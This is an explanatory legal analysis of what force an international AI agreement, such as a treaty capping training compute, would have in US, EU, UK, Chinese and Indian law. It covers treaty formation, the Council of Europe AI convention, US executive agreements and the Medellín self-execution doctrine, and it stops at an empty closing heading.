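# What legal force an international AI agreement would have inside the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and India

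## What an AI agreement is and whom it binds

An international AI agreement is an arrangement between governments about how people may build, train or use artificial intelligence. It can be anything from a convention negotiated over years to a paragraph in two governments' press releases after a summit. Lawyers use the word treaty only for a written agreement between states, or with a body such as the European Union, that binds its parties under international law. A treaty can have any title, and governments have called theirs conventions, protocols, charters and exchanges of notes. A text that records a political commitment but creates no legal duty is a non-binding instrument, even if governments formally sign it.

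Even a treaty in force normally binds only the states that joined it, but companies train most of the largest AI systems. Countries turn their international promises into domestic rules that companies must obey in quite different ways, or do not do so at all.

### Four questions inside the word "binding"

Suppose several governments join a treaty that prohibits AI training above a certain size, and a company in one of those countries then exceeds that limit. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on four separate questions.

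- Does the treaty bind the state towards other states?
- Is its text law in the state's own courts?
- Can a private person sue on it?
- How easily can the government leave?

If the treaty binds the state towards other states, the government that let the company go ahead has breached it. The other governments may protest, demand that it stop the training run, claim reparation or, after a serious enough breach, suspend their own compliance with the treaty. They can take the matter to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction.

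None of this binds the company. To stop or punish it, a regulator or prosecutor needs a rule that domestic courts will apply. In some countries the treaty itself can supply that rule, but in others the legislature has to put it in a statute, and until then the company has done nothing unlawful.

A court may accept that a treaty is part of domestic law and still find that a particular clause creates duties only between governments, so a private person cannot sue over a breach of it. Courts would probably read a clause about notifying foreign ministries this way. A private person is more likely to be able to sue under a clause that promises injured people a remedy.

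Most modern treaties let a state withdraw after a period of notice, and the length of that period limits how much the other parties can rely on the state's promise. Withdrawal does not necessarily change domestic law, since a statute that implemented the treaty can remain in force afterward.

A state's obligations to other states can differ from the rules its companies must follow. The United Kingdom can ratify a treaty and owe full performance to every other party without giving British judges any rule they could apply against a company. A parliament could also enact a limit on AI training after reading a joint press statement. That limit would bind every company in the country, even though the government owed nothing to any other state.

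### Signature, ratification and the duty to perform

States usually accept a treaty in two steps. A minister or head of government signs the text. The state then ratifies it, sometimes years later, by delivering a formal document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Between the two steps, the government obtains any approval its constitution requires. A parliament's vote, which journalists often call ratification, is only this domestic permission, and the state ratifies only when it delivers the document. The parties can also choose to have a treaty take effect on signature, without ratification.

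The rules on what a treaty is and whom it binds are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969 and which came into force in 1980. Of the five legal orders compared here, only China and the United Kingdom are parties to it. The United States signed in 1970 but never ratified, India has not joined, and the EU cannot join because the convention is open only to states. Not being a party matters less than one might expect, because governments and international courts treat the convention's central rules as customary law, which binds states through their general practice rather than through signature.

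Under Article 18, a state that has signed but not yet ratified a treaty must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. This duty is weak, so a government that had signed a treaty limiting AI training could probably still permit training runs above the limit while its legislature considered ratification.

Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds the parties to it, and they must perform it in good faith. This full duty applies to a state only once it has become a party and the treaty has come into force. An agreement among many states normally comes into force only after a set number of them have ratified it.

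Under Article 27, a state may not use its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty. If a government ratifies a training limit and its legislature refuses to pass the necessary statute, the state is in breach, even if its constitution left the government powerless to comply. Its courts may still be right, under that same constitution, not to penalize a company that exceeds the limit.

Article 46 makes one narrow exception. A state can argue that its consent was never valid because whoever gave it broke a domestic rule about the power to make treaties. But the rule must be of fundamental importance, and the violation must be manifest, meaning evident to any other state acting normally and in good faith. Nigeria tried this argument before the ICJ in a case brought by Cameroon. The two heads of state had signed a declaration in 1975 fixing part of their maritime boundary, and Nigeria contended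 that its Supreme Military Council had never approved it, as the constitution then required. In 2002 the court agreed that such rules are fundamental but rejected the argument. It held that a limit on a head of state's power is not manifest unless it has at least been properly publicised, and that states have no general duty to keep track of one another's constitutions. A president who commits a country to an AI treaty by a constitutionally doubtful route may therefore still bind it.

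### Monism and dualism

International law leaves each country to decide whether a treaty is law in its courts. Textbooks divide the answers into dualism, under which a treaty changes domestic law only when the legislature enacts it, and monism, under which a ratified treaty is part of domestic law without a separate statute.

Dualist and monist constitutions both guard against a government using its power over foreign affairs to make law without the legislature. In a dualist country, the government can ratify treaties fairly freely, because domestic law doesn't change until parliament legislates. Monist constitutions tend to require the legislature to approve important treaties before the government may ratify them. The practical difference is that a treaty can bind a dualist country for years while its courts will not enforce it.

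The labels "monist" and "dualist" are rough. The United Kingdom and India are dualist, and the Netherlands is the usual example of monism. The United States has features of both, and China's constitution contains no general rule on how treaties take effect in domestic law. Even in a monist country, a judge has to decide whether a given clause is precise enough to settle a case.

### The Framework Convention

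Only one treaty deals with AI in general. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to uphold principles such as transparency, accountability and privacy. The convention does not limit computing power or provide for international inspections, and the parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

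The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. It will take effect a little over three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the five are by Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The EU deposited it on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and added a declaration on how it will apply the convention to private companies. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by members. Even if all four had arrived by the end of October, it could not come into force before February 2027.

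The United States and the United Kingdom signed the convention on the day it opened for signature but have not ratified it. China and India have neither signed nor ratified it. The EU has accepted it, but the convention is not yet in force, and Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only to treaties in force. So none of the five is currently obliged to perform the convention.

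### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have so far made their common commitments in press statements. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, economic officials from both countries met in New York and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. At the end of the visit, each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council described the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words, with "AI" in place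 of "SI".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Trump told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

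A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more definite, describing an agreement that neither side would launch a major military operation without a human being involved (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how that would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

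The modest format of these statements does not rule out that they create legal duties. In 1994 the ICJ held, in a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, that the signed minutes of a meeting of foreign ministers were a treaty, because they set out commitments that the governments had accepted. Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude a treaty, but the court held that his intentions did not matter. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the court had gone further and held that public statements by France's president and ministers bound France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

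The September statements come closer to that standard than the Shenzhen understanding, which reached the public mainly through one minister's television interview. In September, both governments used the word "agreed" about a concrete thing, but they published separate press texts, and no jointly signed document has been made public. Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), reports that the same visit produced a plan to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, but it mentions no such document for the AI channel. On their published wording, both the September statements and the Shenzhen understanding are non-binding, so if Washington never used the incident channel, Beijing would have a political grievance but no legal claim.

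### A draft treaty that limits AI training

Only proposed agreements contain real limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published one in 2025, a full draft treaty with commentary titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI, a Californian research group, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with present methods.

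Their draft regulates the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. It prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, requires developers to get approval and accept monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict scale below 10^22. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives a lower ceiling of 10^23 for further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the draft would prohibit training either of them again.

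The draft also requires states to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into monitored facilities, so that cheating is easier to detect. A Coalition Technical Body tracks the chips and can revise the thresholds. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, oversees the technical body, acts by unanimous consent and can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director, acting alone, can change a key threshold for up to 30 days. States may request short-notice inspections of a facility, called challenge inspections, and may withdraw from the agreement on 12 months' notice.

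A related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same main ceiling but a council of fifteen states. Its drafters say they are "not well-versed in international law". Even so, its training clause has the usual structure for such a duty. Each party promises not to exceed the thresholds and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. The state makes the promise, and companies appear only as entities it must control. MIRI describes a further article under which each state must create or empower a domestic agency to enforce the research restrictions, which suggests that the treaty could not enforce them alone.

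Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they propose to approach it in stages. MIRI's outline puts secure communication channels between senior American and Chinese officials at an early stage and binding limits later. The September statements announced roughly what that early stage calls for.

### The example agreement

Legal systems are easier to compare when the same text passes through each of them. The example agreement is an invented treaty with six clauses:

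1. Each state prohibits AI training above a set amount of computing power.
2. International inspectors may enter data centres.
3. States notify each other of serious AI incidents.
4. A technical body may lower the limit by decision.
5. People whose rights an AI system violates have an effective remedy.
6. A state may leave on 12 months' notice.

No treaty in force contains the training limit. The example agreement takes the limit, the inspections, the technical body and the notice period, in simplified form, from the draft by Scher and colleagues. In that draft the Executive Council can overrule the technical body, but clause 4 of the example agreement gives no state a veto, which makes it a harder test for constitutions that reserve lawmaking to the legislature. The example agreement leaves out the draft's most contentious parts, including its restrictions on research and its authority for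 military action, as a last resort, against facilities that are developing superintelligence.

The remedy clause, clause 5, adapts Article 14 of the Framework Convention, a treaty that governments have negotiated. Article 14 requires states to adopt or maintain measures that make accessible and effective remedies available for human rights violations caused by AI systems, but only to the extent that their other international obligations already require remedies, and in keeping with their domestic legal systems. Clause 5 drops those qualifications and states the entitlement to a remedy directly, which may decide whether a judge lets a private person rely on it.

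The notification clause is hypothetical. The closest existing arrangement in AI is the US-China channel, which imposes no duty. A 1986 convention on nuclear accidents offers a binding model. States concluded it within months of the Chernobyl disaster, and it requires a government to promptly notify any country that could be affected by a release of radiation.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention as a real comparison

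A hypothetical treaty has no record in parliaments or courts, so the best comparison for how they would treat one is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties. China, India, the United Kingdom and the United States had all ratified it by the time it came into force in 1997. Every EU member state is also a party, but the EU itself is not.

The convention bans parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, or helping anyone else to do so, and it required parties that had such weapons to destroy them. Because the chemicals used in these weapons often have peaceful uses too, the convention also covers ordinary industry. Its annexes list toxic chemicals and their ingredients in three schedules, according to the danger they pose and the extent of their commercial use. Governments must declare the plants that make or handle listed chemicals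 above certain quantities, so they have to collect the figures from private companies.

Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's agency in The Hague, then visit declared plants to check the declarations. Any party can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The inspected state may shield sensitive equipment but cannot refuse the inspection, and the organisation's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspections in the MIRI draft are modelled on this power, which has no practical record because no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

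Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party, in accordance with its own constitutional processes, to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal penalties. Each party must also designate a national authority to deal with the organisation that oversees the convention. The drafters left each state to provide for criminal punishment and foreign inspections through its own legal means, because they did not assume that ratification alone would do so. An AI agreement that limited training and sent inspectors into data centres would need much the same from every state that joined.

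## The forms a United States commitment can take

The United States can make an international commitment in four main forms, which differ in who has to approve them and how American judges will treat them.

| Form | Who approves it | Force inside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Ranks with a federal statute and overrides state law, if courts can apply the provision without a further statute |
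| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, before or after the negotiations | Whatever force Congress gives it in the approving statute |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president alone | Can override state law and settle some private claims, within narrow limits |
| Non-binding instrument | The president or a department | None |

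Under international law, everything in the table except the non-binding instrument is a treaty and binds the United States equally.

The Constitution describes only the Article II procedure, but presidents use it for a small minority of agreements. An executive agreement is any binding agreement made without Article II's Senate vote. A draft of the American Law Institute's guide to US foreign relations law, on the institute's blog The ALI Adviser, gives totals of 60 Article II treaties and 27 executive agreements for the first 50 years under the Constitution, and 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements for 1939 to 1989. Executive agreements now make up about 94% of the total, according to the court opinion in Law.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026), which takes the figure from a 2018 study.

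Most of these agreements have some basis in a vote of Congress. One study found that 88.3% of the agreements made between 1946 and 1972 rested at least partly on a statute, 6.2% on an earlier treaty and 5.5% on the president's authority alone. But the link to Congress can be weak. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, found in *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) that the State Department sometimes cites statutes that do not mention international agreements.

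In 1792, Congress approved the first known congressional-executive agreement in advance by letting the postmaster general arrange mail deliveries with foreign postal services. All 16 comprehensive free trade agreements that the United States has concluded, including the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), have taken this form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025). There is no comparable count of non-binding instruments, because the executive branch did not have to report any of them to Congress until 2023.

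### What an executive agreement can do in court

The Supreme Court has let presidents override state law with agreements that Congress never voted on. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government and, in the same exchange of letters, took over its claims to money that Russian companies had left in the United States. One nationalised company had an account with the New York banker August Belmont, and the federal government sued his executors for the money. A lower court dismissed the suit because New York did not enforce foreign confiscations. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937) the Supreme Court held that the agreement did not need a Senate vote and that it overrode the state's policy.

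*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) went further, because the agreement in that case took away Americans' right to sue Iran in US courts. To free the hostages in Tehran, Jimmy Carter's administration had agreed to send those claims to a tribunal in The Hague. An engineering firm that was suing Iran for more than $3 million objected. The court found no statute that authorised the president to suspend such claims, but it upheld the agreement because Congress had long let presidents settle claims against foreign governments.

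*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that required insurers to disclose policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors collect on them. The president had agreed with Germany to steer such claims toward a German compensation fund. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's policy, even though the agreement did not mention state law.

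All three cases concerned old debts and claims, which presidents have settled since the early republic. None involved a president using an agreement to forbid Americans a business that federal law allowed. A federal appeals court heard a closer case in 1953, over an agreement with Canada to keep Canadian potatoes from being sold as food in the United States. The court refused to enforce the agreement and said that the power to regulate foreign commerce belonged to Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court also declined to extend the claims cases to a president's attempt to make state courts obey an international judgment.

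If a president accepted the example agreement on his own authority, it might displace a conflicting state law, such as one requiring companies to publish incident reports that the governments had promised to keep confidential. It would not make a company's training run illegal. The president could prohibit the run only by using a power that Congress had already granted.

### Whether a president could impose the training limit alone

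Export controls are the most familiar candidate. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the sale of advanced chips abroad and the release of technology to foreigners. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule under the act to control exports of the weights (the learned parameters) of the most advanced closed models, and the Trump administration dropped it four months later. These powers would help to enforce a training limit on other countries, since the government could cut off chips to a violator, but they hardly restrict an American company that trains a model in the United States and keeps it there.

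The Defense Production Act of 1950 applies to domestic companies. It lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A government lawyer could argue that allocating facilities includes keeping data centres from being used for very large training runs. But presidents have used the act mainly to increase or speed up supply, and a lasting cap on private research would be a new use. The act's power to demand information from industry is better suited to AI. Joe Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could use the same power to collect the incident reports that clause 3 of the example agreement requires.

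The most promising text is in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president may, among other things, "regulate" or "prohibit" the use of property and transactions in it if a foreign country or national has an interest in it. In 2025 Trump used the act to impose tariffs on nearly all imports, and small businesses and a group of states sued.

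In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax and that the government could not name any statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political significance. The three liberal justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. Only three justices relied on the doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains, so that part of Roberts's opinion is not binding precedent.

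The ruling does not directly prevent a president from using IEEPA against AI training. A training limit raises no revenue, and the act expressly mentions prohibition. The majority also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports. The requirement of a foreign interest is the greater obstacle. The Treasury reads "interest" broadly, so an order against training runs that foreign investors finance, or that serve customers in named countries, might well be upheld. A cap on every large run in the country would also cover American companies using their own chips and money, and the government would have to explain why the threat came mainly from abroad.

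Even if the government could find a foreign interest in every data centre, a training limit under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would face the reasoning in *Learning Resources*. Chief Justice Roberts counted it against the tariffs that no president had used the Act to impose them in half a century, and nobody has used it to limit domestic computing either. He also refused to exempt emergency statutes from the major questions doctrine. He treated foreign affairs more narrowly, discussing only tariffs, which the Constitution assigns to Congress alone. The three dissenters would have given the president more latitude. The government might therefore win votes for a training limit that it did not win for tariffs, especially if the limit carried out an agreement with China.

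*Dames & Moore* would do little to support a general cap, because the majority in *Learning Resources* called that decision "exceedingly narrow" and Congress has no history of accepting presidential limits on private research. A general cap imposed under any of these three statutes would probably fail in court, while a narrower order aimed at foreign money or foreign customers could survive.

A president could also ask the few American companies able to train models above the limit to promise to stay within it. In 1974 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a similar arrangement, in which foreign steel producers promised the US government that they would limit their exports. The court held that the promises did not intrude on Congress's power over commerce because they were voluntary and unenforceable. Such promises from AI companies might keep the country in compliance for a while,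 but a company could abandon its promise without breaking the law.

### Both houses or two thirds of the Senate

A president who wanted approval from Congress could submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty under Article II or ask both houses to pass a statute. Article II requires 67 votes if all 100 senators are present. An ordinary statute requires a majority in the House and, in practice, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. A special procedure for trade agreements ruled out amendments and filibusters, but it expired in 2021 and never covered AI.

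Scholars have disagreed about whether the treaty and statute routes are interchangeable since Congress approved NAFTA by statute in 1993. Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued that decades of practice had made them so. Laurence Tribe replied that the Senate's two-thirds rule would mean little if a president who lacked the votes there could instead win simple majorities in both houses. A middle position allows a statute only where the subject falls within Congress's own powers, as foreign trade does. A limit on commercial AI training would easily pass that test because it regulates a large interstate industry.

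Opponents would say that the agreement is really arms control, for which presidents have normally gone to the Senate. Clause 1 has no military exception, so it would also limit the Pentagon's own models. An arms control statute dating from 1961, 22 U.S.C. 2573, bars the government from using statutory powers to commit the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless it does so by an Article II treaty or Congress passes further legislation. Whether computing power counts as an armament is an open question. If it does, the statute is a further obstacle to a president acting alone under IEEPA or the Defense Production Act, but approval by both houses would satisfy it.

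Richard Nixon used both routes in 1972, after the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) with the Soviet Union. He sent the treaty limiting missile defences to the Senate. The Interim Agreement, which froze the number of missile launchers for five years, went to both houses, which approved it by joint resolution. The Interim Agreement is a useful precedent for a temporary cap on AI training, but a weaker one for a permanent cap, because the major nuclear arms treaties that followed went to the Senate. Since the early 1990s, the Senate has also attached declarations to several arms control approvals, stating that it expects militarily significant limits to be submitted to it as treaties.

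Courts are unlikely to decide whether an international agreement needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. When opponents of NAFTA argued that it was void without one, a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2001 as a political question, meaning a question for Congress and the president to resolve. An AI agreement that both houses approved would probably be safe from that challenge. The president would have more difficulty with senators unwilling to give up their power to block treaties, because the statute would need some of their votes too.

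### What the government has to disclose

Congress has responded to executive agreements mainly by requiring the executive branch to disclose them. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress every binding agreement not submitted to the Senate as a treaty. Governments could avoid this by making a commitment non-binding, so Congress amended the act in 2022 to address this. Each month, the department must now send Congress the text of agreements concluded in the previous month and the legal authority for each. It must also publish the agreements within 120 days of their taking effect.

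The amended act also covers "qualifying" non-binding instruments. An instrument qualifies if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or the senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the government's arrangements with El Salvador for detaining deported migrants, and the department submitted the text the next month.

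The act has two large gaps. It exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. It also does not expressly require officials to write down non-binding oral commitments, as it does for binding oral agreements.

Compliance has also been poor. In March 2026 the Lawfare Institute, publisher of the national security site Lawfare, sued the State Department for failing to post agreements. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington represents the institute (CREW, 2026). The missing texts include deals on taking in deported migrants and on a minerals fund with Ukraine.

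On 31 August, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington let most of the case proceed. His opinion, which Law.co reproduces, holds that a news organisation suffers a real injury when the government withholds texts that a statute entitles the public to read, and that courts can review the government's failure to meet the 120-day deadline. Boasberg dismissed the claim that the department had adopted a general policy of ignoring the act, for lack of specific facts. CREW's website says the judge agreed that the withholding "likely violates the law", which overstates the ruling. At this stage he had to accept Lawfare's factual allegations, and he found only that they stated a plausible case. The suit now moves to the merits, according to Anderson (2026) in *Why We’re Suing the State Department Over International Agreements*.

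### The incident channel with China

The September incident channel appears to be non-binding, so it gives the US government no new power to make a company report an incident, and officials can pass on only what they learn by other means. It also would not easily override a state's reporting law, because the agreements that overrode state law in *Belmont* and *Garamendi* were binding.

The channel probably qualifies for disclosure. The State Department considers whether an instrument matters to relations with another country and whether it is of congressional or public interest, and a crisis channel between the two leading AI powers meets both criteria. If it took effect when the leaders' meeting ended on 25 September, the department has until 23 January 2027 to publish the text.

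It could stay off the website if the government runs the channel under Pentagon or intelligence authority, which would exempt it, or if the two sides have no common text beyond their press statements, which would leave little to publish. The November understanding on keeping humans involved in military operations is even more likely to go unpublished, since it concerns the armed forces and may never have been written down. A written request from a committee's senior minority member would not help in either case, because it cannot lift the exemption and the act does not clearly require officials to put an oral, non-binding commitment on paper.

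## Self-execution: when a treaty is United States law without a statute

Under Article VI of the US Constitution, federal statutes and "all Treaties" that the United States makes are "the supreme Law of the Land", and judges in every state must follow them. American courts nevertheless apply a treaty provision directly only if they consider it self-executing, and they refuse to apply many ratified treaties until Congress passes a statute to carry them out. The United States is therefore less monist than a plain reading of this Supremacy Clause suggests. Even if the Senate approved a treaty limiting AI training and the president ratified it, a judge would apply the limit to a company without a statute only if the judge considered it self-executing.

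The framers wanted courts to enforce treaties. During the Revolutionary War, several states let residents cancel debts to British creditors by paying the state treasury. The peace treaty of 1783 promised creditors that no legal obstacle would stop them from collecting, but the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, provided no way to make the states keep that promise. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, the framers put treaties into the Supremacy Clause to solve this problem. In *Ware v. Hylton* (1796), the Supreme Court ruled for a British creditor against a Virginia debtor, although Congress had passed no statute to carry out the treaty.

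### Foster and Percheman

The exception comes from *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), in which two claimants relied on a Spanish land grant. Spain had ceded Florida to the United States in an 1819 treaty, which said that earlier Spanish grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" to their holders. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that a treaty is equivalent to a statute "whenever it operates of itself without the aid of any legislative provision", but that if the parties promise to do something later, the legislature must act before courts have a rule to apply. He read "shall be ratified" as a promise that Congress would confirm the grants. Congress had not confirmed this one, so the claimants lost.

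Four years later, in *United States v. Percheman* (1833), another landholder relied on the same article. This time the court saw the Spanish text, which was equally authentic and is closer to "shall remain ratified and confirmed". Because of this difference in wording, Marshall abandoned his 1829 reading and held that the treaty had confirmed the grants by its own force.

The exception stayed narrow for a long time afterwards. According to *International Law at a Crossroads*, courts presumed into the early twentieth century that a treaty was self-executing whenever it created a private right. The Supreme Court's cases concerned contracts, property and inheritance, detention, and the right to carry on a trade.

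### The Medellín case

The leading modern decision on self-execution is the Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). A Texas court sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death for his part in the rape and murder of two teenage girls in Houston in 1993. The police never told him that the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, a 1963 treaty, entitled him to have the Mexican consulate informed of his arrest. He first complained about this after his appeal had failed, and the Texas courts held that he was too late.

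Mexico then sued the United States at the ICJ over his case and others like it. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction over such disputes in a protocol to the consular convention. In its *Avena* judgment of 2004, the ICJ found violations in the cases of 51 named Mexicans, including Medellín. It required the United States to review their convictions and sentences "by means of its own choosing", even where state law barred their objections as too late. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments in cases to which it is a party.

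In February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum stating that the United States would meet this obligation by having state courts give effect to the judgment. A week later his administration withdrew from the protocol to prevent further cases of this kind from reaching the ICJ. Medellín returned to the Texas courts with the judgment and the memorandum, but they rejected his claim, and the Supreme Court upheld that result by six votes to three. All nine justices accepted that the United States owed Mexico the review, but the majority held that neither document obliged Texas judges to provide it.

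### The majority's argument and the replies to it

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices, started from the rule that a treaty is a compact between nations. It becomes domestic law only if Congress implements it, or if the treaty itself conveys an intention that it be self-executing and the Senate approves it on those terms. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting for three, thought the Supremacy Clause set the opposite starting point. He listed 29 cases in which the Supreme Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing, and found only two that went the other way, one of them *Foster*. Roberts replied that the appeals courts had regularly found treaties non-self-executing.

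Legal scholars disagree on the same point. Michael Ramsey (2015) argues that the private intentions of the American treaty makers cannot undo the Constitution's command that judges "shall be bound". Bradley (2009) defends the doctrine in *Self-Execution and Treaty Duality*, pointing out that a treaty operates both between nations and inside the country, and arguing that the Supremacy Clause does not settle how far courts should enforce it. Ramsey's view fits the constitutional text better, but almost two centuries of practice since *Foster* support Bradley's.

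Roberts read "undertakes to comply" in Article 94 as a commitment to future action by the political branches, because the article contains no "shall" or "must" and gives courts no instruction. Breyer answered with a 1939 dictionary that defines "undertake" as taking on an obligation to perform. He also cited the Charter's Spanish text, "compromete a cumplir", which he read as a present duty, much as the Court had relied on the Spanish text to decide *Percheman*. He doubted that courts could tell from a treaty's language whether it is self-executing. Britain always needs an act of Parliament and the Netherlands often needs no legislation, so negotiators from many countries have no reason to write a clause about how one of them will apply the treaty. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed only with the result, found the case closer than Roberts did but also thought the phrase most naturally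 meant a promise to take further steps.

The third step concerned remedies. If a state ignores an ICJ judgment, Article 94 lets the other side go to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Roberts reasoned that the Senate had approved the Charter knowing the United States could refuse to comply, and that automatic enforcement by judges would remove that choice. Breyer thought the veto mattered when the government had decided to defy a judgment, but here the president wanted to obey and Congress had not objected. Even if judges enforced the judgment, Congress could still prevent compliance, because a later federal statute overrides an earlier treaty in American courts.

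Roberts added that ICJ judgments bind only the states in the case, and Medellín was not a party. Medellín's lawyers also could not name any country whose courts treat such judgments as binding. Breyer replied that Mexico had sued on behalf of the named prisoners, which is an ordinary way for a state to protect its citizens abroad.

Roberts and Breyer disagreed about who should decide whether a treaty is law without a statute. Roberts wanted senators to know from the text what they were voting for. Breyer would have looked at the provision's subject and asked whether it gives individuals specific rights, whether judges have definite standards to apply, and whether enforcement would require a new kind of lawsuit or cause conflict with the other branches. Roberts objected that this would let judges choose which treaties were law.

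David Sloss (2012) rejects the premise, shared by the majority and many lower courts, that self-execution depends on what the treaty makers intended. He calls that intent fictitious and argues that self-execution involves two questions. The first is what the treaty requires of the United States, which is a matter of interpreting the treaty. The second is which American institution has the authority to carry it out, which depends on the Constitution and statutes. His approach fits the way treaties are negotiated better than the majority's does, but the lower courts must follow the majority.

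### Why the president could not fill the gap

The Bush administration agreed that the treaties were not self-executing but argued that the president could still make the judgment binding on the states, reasoning mainly that a treaty obligation implies a power to carry it out. Roberts rejected this argument because the Senate approves a non-self-executing treaty on the understanding that it will not change domestic law by itself, so a president who gives it that effect acts against that understanding. The Constitution offers two ways to turn an international promise into domestic law, through a self-executing treaty approved by two thirds of the Senate or through a statute passed by both houses.

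The government also relied on the claims-settlement power recognized in *Belmont* and *Dames & Moore*, but Roberts found no precedent for using it to order state courts to reopen criminal judgments.

The Supreme Court's opinion in *Medellín v. Texas* left the president free to comply with a non-self-executing treaty by other lawful means. After a 1984 ICJ judgment on the sea boundary with Canada, for example, a federal agency issued a rule to comply. A president who had ratified a non-self-executing AI treaty could likewise use existing statutory powers to carry it out, but the treaty would add no new power over companies. The federal government can also try to persuade states to comply. Oklahoma's governor commuted the death sentence of another prisoner named in the ICJ's *Avena* judgment after the State Department asked him to consider the country's obligations, but Texas executed Medellín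 in August 2008.

### How courts have read Medellín since

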